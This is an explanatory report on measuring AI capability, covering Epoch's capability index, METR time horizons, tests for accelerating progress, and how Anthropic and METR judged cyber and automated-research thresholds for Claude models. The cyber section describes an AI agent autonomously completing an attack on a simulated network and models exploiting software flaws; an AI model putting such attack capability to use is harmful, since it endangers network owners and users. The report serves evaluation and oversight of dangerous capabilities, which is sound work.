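GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, so the formula gives it a horizon of about three hours. METR's estimate was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 40, so the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units or so, or about 4.5 ECI points. If ability rose by 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months.

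Most single benchmarks predicted the horizon less well. GPQA-Diamond scores had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-Bench Verified did worse than assigning every model the average horizon, even though METR's tasks are mostly software work. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both results, and such a small sample can easily produce a value that high.

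The same caution applies to the index, because its prediction was also tested on only about ten models. Both measures also rise with release date, and any two measures that do so will correlate when the sample covers several years. The result supports using the index and the horizon to track the same broad improvement. It is much weaker evidence that the index predicts which of two models from the same month has the longer horizon.

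The straight line also relates ability to the logarithm of the horizon, not to the horizon in hours. This may be because the time people need for a task tends to multiply, rather than grow by equal amounts, as the task gets harder for them. If so, an AI system whose ability rose in equal steps would manage tasks whose human times grew by equal factors, and exponential growth in hours would partly reflect how people slow down on hard work.

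Treating time horizons as direct units of capability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, so the gain between these two consecutive versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

### Fitting two lines to find an acceleration

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, with the date of the break estimated as part of the fit, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means steady progress, and they set 2 as the threshold for an acceleration. In the real data, the break fell in April 2024 and the ratio was 1.95, just under the threshold. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio was about 1.7 and the break fell in mid-2024. METR's results had already suggested a similar change, from a doubling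 time of seven months to one of four, a ratio of 1.75.

To find out how quickly the method would detect a real acceleration, they applied it to simulated data. The simulated models' abilities rose steadily, then faster from a chosen date, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%.

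With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise affected this delay the most. Increasing it from half the usual amount to four times as much lengthened the delay by a factor of 4.1 on average, while the size of the acceleration had little effect. Epoch AI suggests that such a test could give early warning if AI systems began to automate AI research and progress suddenly accelerated.

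This speed comes with many false alarms. When the invented histories contained no acceleration, the method still produced a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in five contained a real doubling of pace and the method never missed one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

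False alarms are common partly because few models set records, and a computer that can place the break anywhere can put it just before a lucky run of strong releases. The simulations also contained one sharp break, whereas Epoch AI thinks a real acceleration might be gradual.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using the two-line test in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic fits its own version of the ECI to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's.

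The test is meant to help show whether AI is speeding up AI research. If capability were not accelerating, Anthropic could be fairly confident that AI was not causing an acceleration. But if capability were accelerating, there could be many causes.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous record-setting models Anthropic used as the break point. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, which gives the lowest ratio. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, which gives the highest. The earlier pace is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later pace.

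The steepest line covers only the two months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a jump of several points becomes a very high annual rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the later slope would have been a third lower and the ratio about 2.9 instead of 4.3. The lower ratio is less sensitive to the release date because it spreads the jump over more than four months, but it still depends heavily on one model.

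Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, since a different but equally reasonable set could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. The ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic left out groups of benchmarks or models. Anthropic also refitted the whole scale using only the data available at each past release date, to see whether every new model looks like a turning point when it first appears.

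Anthropic accepted that its capability trend had steepened but denied that AI had doubled the pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people who had worked on the model credited the identifiable gains to human research. Anthropic says it can't publish the details because the research is sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. Outsiders therefore have to take the main part of the explanation on trust, even though Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

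A rise in the scores up to Claude Mythos Preview can reflect only the help that earlier models gave, not what the new model will contribute to its successors. Anthropic's staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas, and the company calculated that overall progress would speed up by less than a factor of two. Several early reports that the model had made a major discovery by itself also proved overstated when examined. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written.

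Later models provide a better test of whether progress sped up or jumped once, because only a faster pace should continue. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 were on the trend from before Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5 was the first model in the Opus line to score above that trend. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive.

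By September, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had settled on the view that Claude Mythos Preview raised the whole trend line once and that progress then continued at about its former rate. The scores are consistent with this. Claude Mythos 5.1 came out less than six weeks after Claude Opus 5 and scored 1.25 points higher, a pace of about 12 points a year. At 67.4 points a year, the gain would have been about 7 points. Two neighboring models with wide error bars are not enough to be sure, but a lasting fourfold acceleration now looks unlikely.

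The method makes it hard at first to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. It fits two lines that meet at a break, so the slope can change but the fit can't include a sudden step. If the jump occurs at the last model in the series, it appears as a steeper slope, and only results from later models can reveal that the trend wasn't real.

### How the S-curve sets the spacing

All of these rates assume that ten points at the bottom of the scale represent as much progress as ten points at the top. Whether they do depends on the link function, the assumed curve that converts the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score. The ECI uses an S-curve, which the table compares with a straight line for a benchmark with a slope of 1.

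| Improvement in score | Gain in ability, S-curve | Gain in ability, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| From 90% to 99% | 2.4 | 0.09 |

The second improvement is more than twice as large as the first on the S-curve, but less than half as large on the straight line. Ho and colleagues fitted their data both ways, cutting the straight line off at 0% and 100%. The straight line had an R² of 0.868 and the S-curve 0.864, and the two predicted left-out scores about equally well. The scores alone therefore give little reason to prefer one spacing to the other.

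Both versions also assume that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the spacing of the scale would be arbitrary. Someone could double the length of the scale between 140 and 150, adjust every benchmark's curve to match, and predict the same benchmark scores. The order of the systems would not change, but the measured pace of progress through that part of the scale would double.

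Epoch has some reason to treat the scale as roughly linear. The fit uses no information about dates or computing power, yet frontier ability rises almost linearly with time and with the logarithm of training compute. It also rises almost linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A scale with badly distorted spacing would probably not produce such simple patterns. They don't prove that the scale's steps are equal, however, because the time horizon in hours follows an equally simple pattern and gives a very different picture of recent progress.

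Users' impressions don't settle the question either. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But in a version of the fit that includes older data, an early GPT-3 model has an ability of 1.01, GPT-4 has 1.62 and GPT-5 has 2.61, which makes the second step about 60% larger than the first. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that the estimates for early models are unreliable. The spacing of the scale could also be wrong.

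Other plausible curves would probably change the gaps between neighboring models more than the overall shape of the chart. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the original ones. But rank is a very poor measure of pace. If a company released one large upgrade at the end of a year, the record would move up by one place, whereas releasing the same improvement in twelve monthly steps would move it up by twelve. Since ranks can still produce a chart that looks much the same, the smoothness of the ECI chart is weak evidence that its spacing is right.

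### Why the 2024 bend may be partly an artefact

The spacing matters most for the claim that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, because the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Benchmark builders want tests that separate current systems, and they have little use for one on which every system scores 0% or 100%, so the set of benchmarks changes as models improve.

Newer benchmarks also tend to have steeper curves. In Epoch's data, benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Without the fit's penalty on large values, the ratio is closer to two.

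An error in a benchmark's slope could distort the measured rate of progress. Suppose that models improve by 10 index points a year. After a year, a model that starts at 50% would reach 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and 88% on one with a slope of 0.2. An analyst who mistakenly gave the second benchmark a slope of 0.1 would read the 88% as a gain of 20 index points and conclude that the rate of progress had doubled.

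The ECI fit estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so it could distinguish faster progress from steeper tests if enough scores overlapped and all the curves had the same shape. But the overlap is limited and the curves are only approximately alike, so the fit could attribute some of the benchmarks' steepness to the models' abilities. It could also make the opposite error and hide a real acceleration.

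The subject of the tests also changed. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onward cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. If a model improves mainly in those subjects, a single-number index shows only a higher score. A fixed set of tests with more reading comprehension and fewer olympiad problems might have shown a smaller bend.

METR's time horizon bends at about the same time, but it may have the same weakness. The shortest tasks, about a quarter of METR's collection, are single steps of software work, while most of the longer ones require a chain of steps. If a system's chance of completing each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on individual steps would therefore look like faster progress once systems had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. Progress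 in METR's results does speed up near that point, so the two bends may be the same artefact, which would make their agreement much less persuasive.

Epoch compared the ECI with three other series: a subset of mathematics benchmarks, the time horizon, and scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first two also accelerated in 2024, which supports a real change, but WeirdML did not. Only one of the mathematics benchmarks dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the newer ones, so the change of benchmarks could explain the acceleration in that subset, as it could in the full index. WeirdML is a single test, so a change of benchmarks cannot distort its trend, and its lack of acceleration is what a sceptic of the change would expect. But WeirdML is also narrow, and progress on it could have differed from progress elsewhere.

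Neither the random removal of benchmarks described earlier nor the simulations settle the dispute. Every random selection keeps roughly the same mixture of older, gentler tests and newer, steeper ones, and the simulated benchmarks became harder at a constant rate without shifting towards whatever the latest models did best. There was probably some real acceleration, because reasoning models could solve problems that earlier models could not, but the data don't support a precise factor such as 1.95.

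### What the order of systems can establish

Many conclusions still hold if only the order of the systems on an index can be trusted, and not the distances between them. A new record is still a record, and the date when the frontier first passed a given system's level stays the same. Stretching the scale also leaves systems with equal scores equal. An evaluator can therefore reliably estimate a lag in months by finding the leading side's earlier model of equal ability, but not by dividing a gap in points by a rate of progress.

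The same reasoning applies to the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, which Ho and colleagues estimate falls about sixfold each year. Their main calculation uses the spacing, because it assumes that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power. But they also grouped models into narrow bands of similar ability and tracked the smallest amount of computing power in each band, which requires little more than knowing which models are about equal. Both approaches are very uncertain for other reasons. The main one gave anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction, because only three families of models had enough data.

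The order of the models is even enough to compare the sizes of some steps. However the scale is stretched, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 must be larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5, because o3 lies between the other two. But stretching the scale can change whether the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because neither step contains the other.

Claims about acceleration and forecasts that extend the trend line all depend on the distances between scores. Ho and colleagues projected the frontier to October 2028 and translated the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That wide interval doesn't include the possibility that the spacing changes in a part of the scale that no system has reached. Predicting that better systems will exist by then is much safer than predicting how much better they will be.

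### What happens when hard tests run out

Even an index with perfect spacing becomes less precise when the best systems become too capable for its tests. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, whose capability exceeded the difficulty of most benchmarks in the company's index. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refits the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

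The table shows the scores in Anthropic's September 2026 system card.

| Model | Benchmarks | Score | 95% interval | Distance to lower and upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97 | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 | 3.2 and 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 | 3.4 and 6.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 46 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 3.8 and 7.0 |

All three intervals extend almost twice as far above the score as below it, as one would expect from tests that are too easy. If a system solves most of the tasks, its true ability can't be far below its score but could be far above it. The interval for Claude Mythos 5.1 is almost 11 points wide, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year, while its lead over Claude Opus 5 equals about one month.

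Small revisions to scores can also be larger than the differences readers care about. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1. In September, after new models and evaluations were added to the fit, the same model scored 160.7. The September fit puts Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly ahead, at 162.0, but anyone who compared the headline figures in the two system cards would conclude that it was slightly less capable than Claude Opus 5. A chart of progress should therefore take all its scores from one fit rather than from successive announcements.

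The time horizon becomes fragile in the same region, where METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best systems. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks. Changing those failures to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, even though the model's results are now better. This happens because METR fits one S-curve to the results for all task lengths. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

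More hard tests would narrow the intervals, but people have to write them faster than models improve, and skilled people also have to complete the long tasks for comparison. Until enough such tests exist, an acceleration will be hardest to detect at the frontier, where it would matter most. Ho and colleagues needed two to three months to detect a doubling of pace in their simulations, but those simulations assumed an ordinary amount of noise, and the newest models have the noisiest scores.

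## Judging whether a system is capable enough

A company that wants an AI system to process its invoices has to make a sufficiency judgement, a decision about whether a system is capable enough for a stated task, role or danger threshold. A chart of progress doesn't show whether today's best system is good enough for that work. The judgement doesn't depend on how a system compares with its rivals. If every candidate makes too many mistakes, even the best one is unsuitable, and if all of them are good enough, the company can choose the cheapest.

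Many jobs also need several skills at once, and a total can hide that a system lacks one of them. If coding is weighted at 70% and mathematics at 30%, system A from the earlier example (80 in coding, 60 in mathematics) leads system B (70 and 75) by 74 to 71.5. But if a job needs at least 65 in both skills, only B can do it.

### Averages and minimum requirements

One remedy is to keep a single number but combine the scores using a formula that penalizes low scores, such as the geometric mean. The harmonic mean, which is based on their reciprocals, penalizes them more, and the minimum uses only the lowest score. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean 30, the harmonic mean 18 and the minimum 10.

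These are the results for A and B, again with coding at 70% wherever weights apply:

| Method | A (80, 60) | B (70, 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 74 | 71.5 |
| Geometric mean | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 72.7 | 71.4 |
| Minimum | 60 | 70 |

A stays ahead under all three means, so a stricter mean doesn't guarantee that the winner meets the job's requirements. The minimum puts B first, but it would mislead an employer whose job needs 75 in coding and 55 in mathematics, which A can do and B can't. It is safer to give each system one number per job, by subtracting each requirement from the matching score and taking the smallest margin. For the first job this gives −5 for A and +5 for B, and for the second it gives +5 for A and −5 for B.

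*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of people to measure ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, and each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. A system with full marks on everything except long-term memory storage would score 90% and still have what Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

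A system scores 100% only if it gets full marks on every ability, so an average of 100% can't mislead anyone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly interprets the definition of AGI as requiring parity across the whole profile, which the uneven systems of 2024 and 2025 lack. Intermediate scores can mislead, because readers are tempted to take 57% to mean a little over halfway to AGI.

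Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter score. It starts from the generalized mean,

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s_n are the scores on the separate abilities. The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. It gives the arithmetic mean at 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the minimum as p falls further. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence score.

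| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati's 58 for GPT-5 is one point above the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

The coherence score exposes GPT-5's missing ability, but its exact value means little. A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1. If he had used one hundredth, the geometric mean would have been about 39, and the coherence score would have risen with it. Fourati's external check is also weak. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. But GPT-5.5 has since scored 79% on that test, and that doesn't mean it is 79% of the way to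 AGI.

A strict mean also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5's 60% for hearing comes from full marks in speech recognition, partial marks for its voice and zeros in phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean within hearing would reduce that score to almost zero. If the list of abilities is long enough, almost any system will have a zero somewhere. Fourati also applies the method to 17 public benchmarks. GPT-5.1's lowest score is 1%, on a set of very hard contest mathematics problems, which gives an accountant's office no reason to reject the system.

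A real gap in ability may not matter for a particular job, because users find ways around it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for a system's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from, such as an entire codebase. They regard this as a costly way of hiding the gap that fails on work requiring days or weeks of accumulated experience. But it may be all the user needs for a job that takes an hour and starts afresh each time. Whether a zero disqualifies a system therefore depends on the job, and no choice of mean can take the job into account.

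### How often the system has to succeed

A system may have every skill a job needs and still fail too often. METR's time horizon shows how much shorter tasks must be for a system to succeed more reliably. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, so these two figures determine the rest of its S-curve.

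| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolated from the curve, so their exact values are unreliable. A few faulty test tasks, or a few odd failures on easy ones, could account for the 7 seconds. But for any curve that falls this gently, a modest increase in the required success rate greatly shortens the tasks that one can hand over.

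The 50% horizon is the relevant one when mistakes are easy to spot and the system can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. Real attempts are less independent. GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt, so retrying could not raise its success rate on those tasks above about two-thirds. An accounts department that can't check every payment needs a success rate close to 100%, while a criminal who loses nothing by failing may accept one success in ten attempts.

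Since January 2026, METR has measured newer systems on a larger suite, with 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 and a half hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%, a wider ratio than its predecessor's. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error runs from 5 to 66 hours. An employer can't tell from that range whether the model would complete half of all eight-hour tasks.

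Differences between 80% horizons can also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is close to the upper end of the 2-to-30-minute range. A slightly weaker system could have an 80% horizon of only a few minutes, so the difference between 5 minutes and 27 may be a poor measure of how much better one system is.

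A system can also pass a test despite mistakes that would matter in a job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which includes that very few of the tasks penalize a single error and that none involves other agents. A system that makes a wrong payment and then corrects it passes the test, but in a real job the money may already be gone. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers early evidence from real work. It reports that from June to October 2026, the length of OpenAI's in-house tasks that its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and the mix of tasks inside one company can change. Still, an employer should give more weight to results on work like its own than to a longer horizon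 on tidier tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

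### The cyber threshold

A system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that can attack critical infrastructure and from AI that can do all AI research by itself, and they say such systems may arrive before or after AGI. Judging whether a system has reached a danger threshold therefore requires evidence about that particular danger.

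Claude Mythos Preview is a test case for judging whether a system is capable enough to carry out cyberattacks. It scored well above the trend on Anthropic's general index. The steepest of the company's fits implies a score about nine points higher than the earlier pace would have produced, or roughly half a year of extra progress. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI. On that index the model was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A domain index is better evidence of cyber capability than a general one, since mathematics and reading scores can't raise it. But a lead over the trend is still a relative measure, and it doesn't show which networks the model could break into.

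More direct evidence came from Cooling Tower, a simulated network that the UK's AISI uses to test whether an AI agent can find and carry out a complete attack by itself. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the other models succeeded in none. This is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than the others. If it and one rival were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, all three would fall to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The result is much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview is capable enough, because a single success proves that it can complete the attack in the simulation. Three in ten is only a rough guide to how often it would succeed, since the data are compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%, and a real network may have better defences.

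The Cyber-ECI does not include this result because it uses the average number of steps a model completes, and AISI had published only how many of Mythos Preview's attempts completed every step. A reader who saw only the index would have missed the finding that matters most to someone defending such a network.

Even a cyber index mixes different skills. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI test the second skill, and Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The indirect evidence about finding flaws is hard to interpret. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered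 up to $100 million in credits for this work, so part of the rise may have come from more searching. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real.

Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the large advance was in exploiting them. This makes the advance more serious, because if finding flaws was no longer the obstacle, getting better at exploiting them could enable a system to complete an attack it couldn't before, even if its average across all cyber skills rose only moderately.

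### The research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research relies more on an index. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026, which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI automation caused the speedup, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

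An index can help with the first condition but not the second. In April, the index prompted the search for causes, but Anthropic relied mainly on interviews with researchers to judge that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic again judged that its models had not reached the threshold.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, in which case Anthropic was wrong to judge that they hadn't.

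Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These figures come from METR's main report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold of 2 lies inside the interval, so the index doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The ratio also depends on how the scale is spaced, as any such ratio does.

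The result also depends on which models the chart includes. With only released models, progress could look like a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, which was Anthropic's view by September. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the scores of unreleased models no longer fit that account, and that including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders usually see only released models, so a developer could cross such a threshold months before the public chart showed it.

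Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall best guess is also a doubling of pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average. As with Claude Mythos Preview, that is far more than the gain in pace, and people may overestimate their own productivity.

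Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He promised an analysis of where the company stands against its own policy.

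Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so a ratio of 1.9 that is still rising could be enough.

Doubling the pace of research requires less of AI models than doing research without people. In METR's November tests, METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new evaluations of AI systems useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company can double its pace despite such weaknesses, because its researchers choose the questions and its models do much of the rest. Full automation would require the models to have that judgement too. The same mix of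 strengths and weaknesses can therefore be enough for the first threshold but not the second, and a higher total score would not show that the models had gained the missing skill.

### One number as a screen

A single number is most defensible here as a screen, a first test to identify which systems need a closer look. A screen can be wrong about some systems, provided it misses very few that matter and evaluators can afford to run it.

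The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the amount of computation in training as an initial screen. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model trained with less computation in the same category based on other evidence.

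Training compute measures what went into a model, not what the model can do, so it is not a capability index. Its advantages as a first screen are that a developer can estimate it before training begins and that a model can't lower it by doing badly on a test. But as training becomes more efficient, equally capable models can fall below a fixed compute limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate with great uncertainty, a model that needed 10^25 operations one year would need fewer than 2 × 10^24 the next, and would fall below a limit of 10^25. A screen based on a capability index would still catch that model, but later, and only if the tests were hard enough and the model performed as well as it could.

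Where to set the limit depends on the cost of mistakes. A false alarm is a harmless system that the screen flags, and a miss is a dangerous one that it lets through. Suppose that F is the cost of a false alarm, M is the cost of a miss and p is the probability that a system is dangerous. Leaving the system alone has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is the cheaper choice if

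p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as flagging a safe one, evaluators should flag any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

An invented example shows why one limit can't serve every purpose. Of 100 systems, five are dangerous, and missing a dangerous one causes a loss of 100 units. A false alarm might cause a loss of 1 unit if it only leads to a closer study, but 20 if it leads directly to a delayed release.

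| Limit | Dangerous systems caught | False alarms | Total cost if an alarm means a study | Total cost if an alarm means a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 5 | 25 | 25 | 500 |
| High | 4 of 5 | 5 | 105 | 200 |

The low limit is much better for deciding which systems to study but much worse for deciding which to hold back, so it makes sense to use it to trigger a study and then base the decision to hold a system back on that study.

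The consequences of a real mistake are harder to quantify, but the research threshold illustrates them. According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Those protections may come too late if Anthropic reaches the threshold without noticing, but if it raises the alarm too early, it spends money and slows its research for a danger that has not arrived. Restricting a cyber model because of a false alarm also keeps it from many people who would use it to repair their software.

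An index is useful for more than screening if someone has calibrated it against outcomes on the task itself. Suppose an insurance company tries a dozen systems on its own past claims and finds that those with an index score of 140 handle 60% of claims correctly, and those with 150 handle 90%. If the log-odds of success rise linearly with the score, a score of about 154 corresponds to 95%. If the company needs 95%, it can then shortlist new systems from their index scores alone.

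The company can then use the score to predict a system's performance on claims, but the prediction is only as good as the trial behind it. A system with an unusual profile may do worse than its score predicts, and a curve fitted to scores between 140 and 150 is unreliable for a system at 170. The relationship between score and performance can also change if developers start to train on the index's tests. A short trial of the shortlisted system on recent claims would reveal most of these problems. The index is valuable to the company because this trial would cost far less than testing every system on the market.

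### The OECD's nine scales

When initial screening has flagged a system, or a job is too important to rely on a shortlist, the evaluator needs a profile of the system's capabilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body that advises governments, has built one with nine scales and no total score. Three of them concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, the handling of objects, and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, problem solving, social interaction, creativity, critical thinking (together with metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking), and knowledge (together with learning and memory). The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains the method.

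Each scale has five levels, which differ in kind and not just in score. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers all aspects of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably, so an occasional success at a higher level doesn't count. Many of the higher levels have no formal tests, so experts use their own judgement there.

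The OECD's first ratings date from November 2024, so they don't describe current systems, but they show how a profile works. The best language models were at about level 3 for language, a level that includes reliably interpreting meaning and scoring essays. ChatGPT was at level 2 for social interaction. An employer looking for a customer adviser could see from the two ratings that social interaction was more likely to cause problems than language, which an average of 2.5 would have hidden.

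Levels can also hide differences between systems. The social interaction scale combines seven dimensions, and both ChatGPT and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, were at level 2. ChatGPT had a good social memory but no body, while AIBO had a body and was worse at solving social problems. The OECD gave language models no single level for problem solving. They could understand problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. Each scale therefore has the same difficulty as a total, though over a smaller range of skills.

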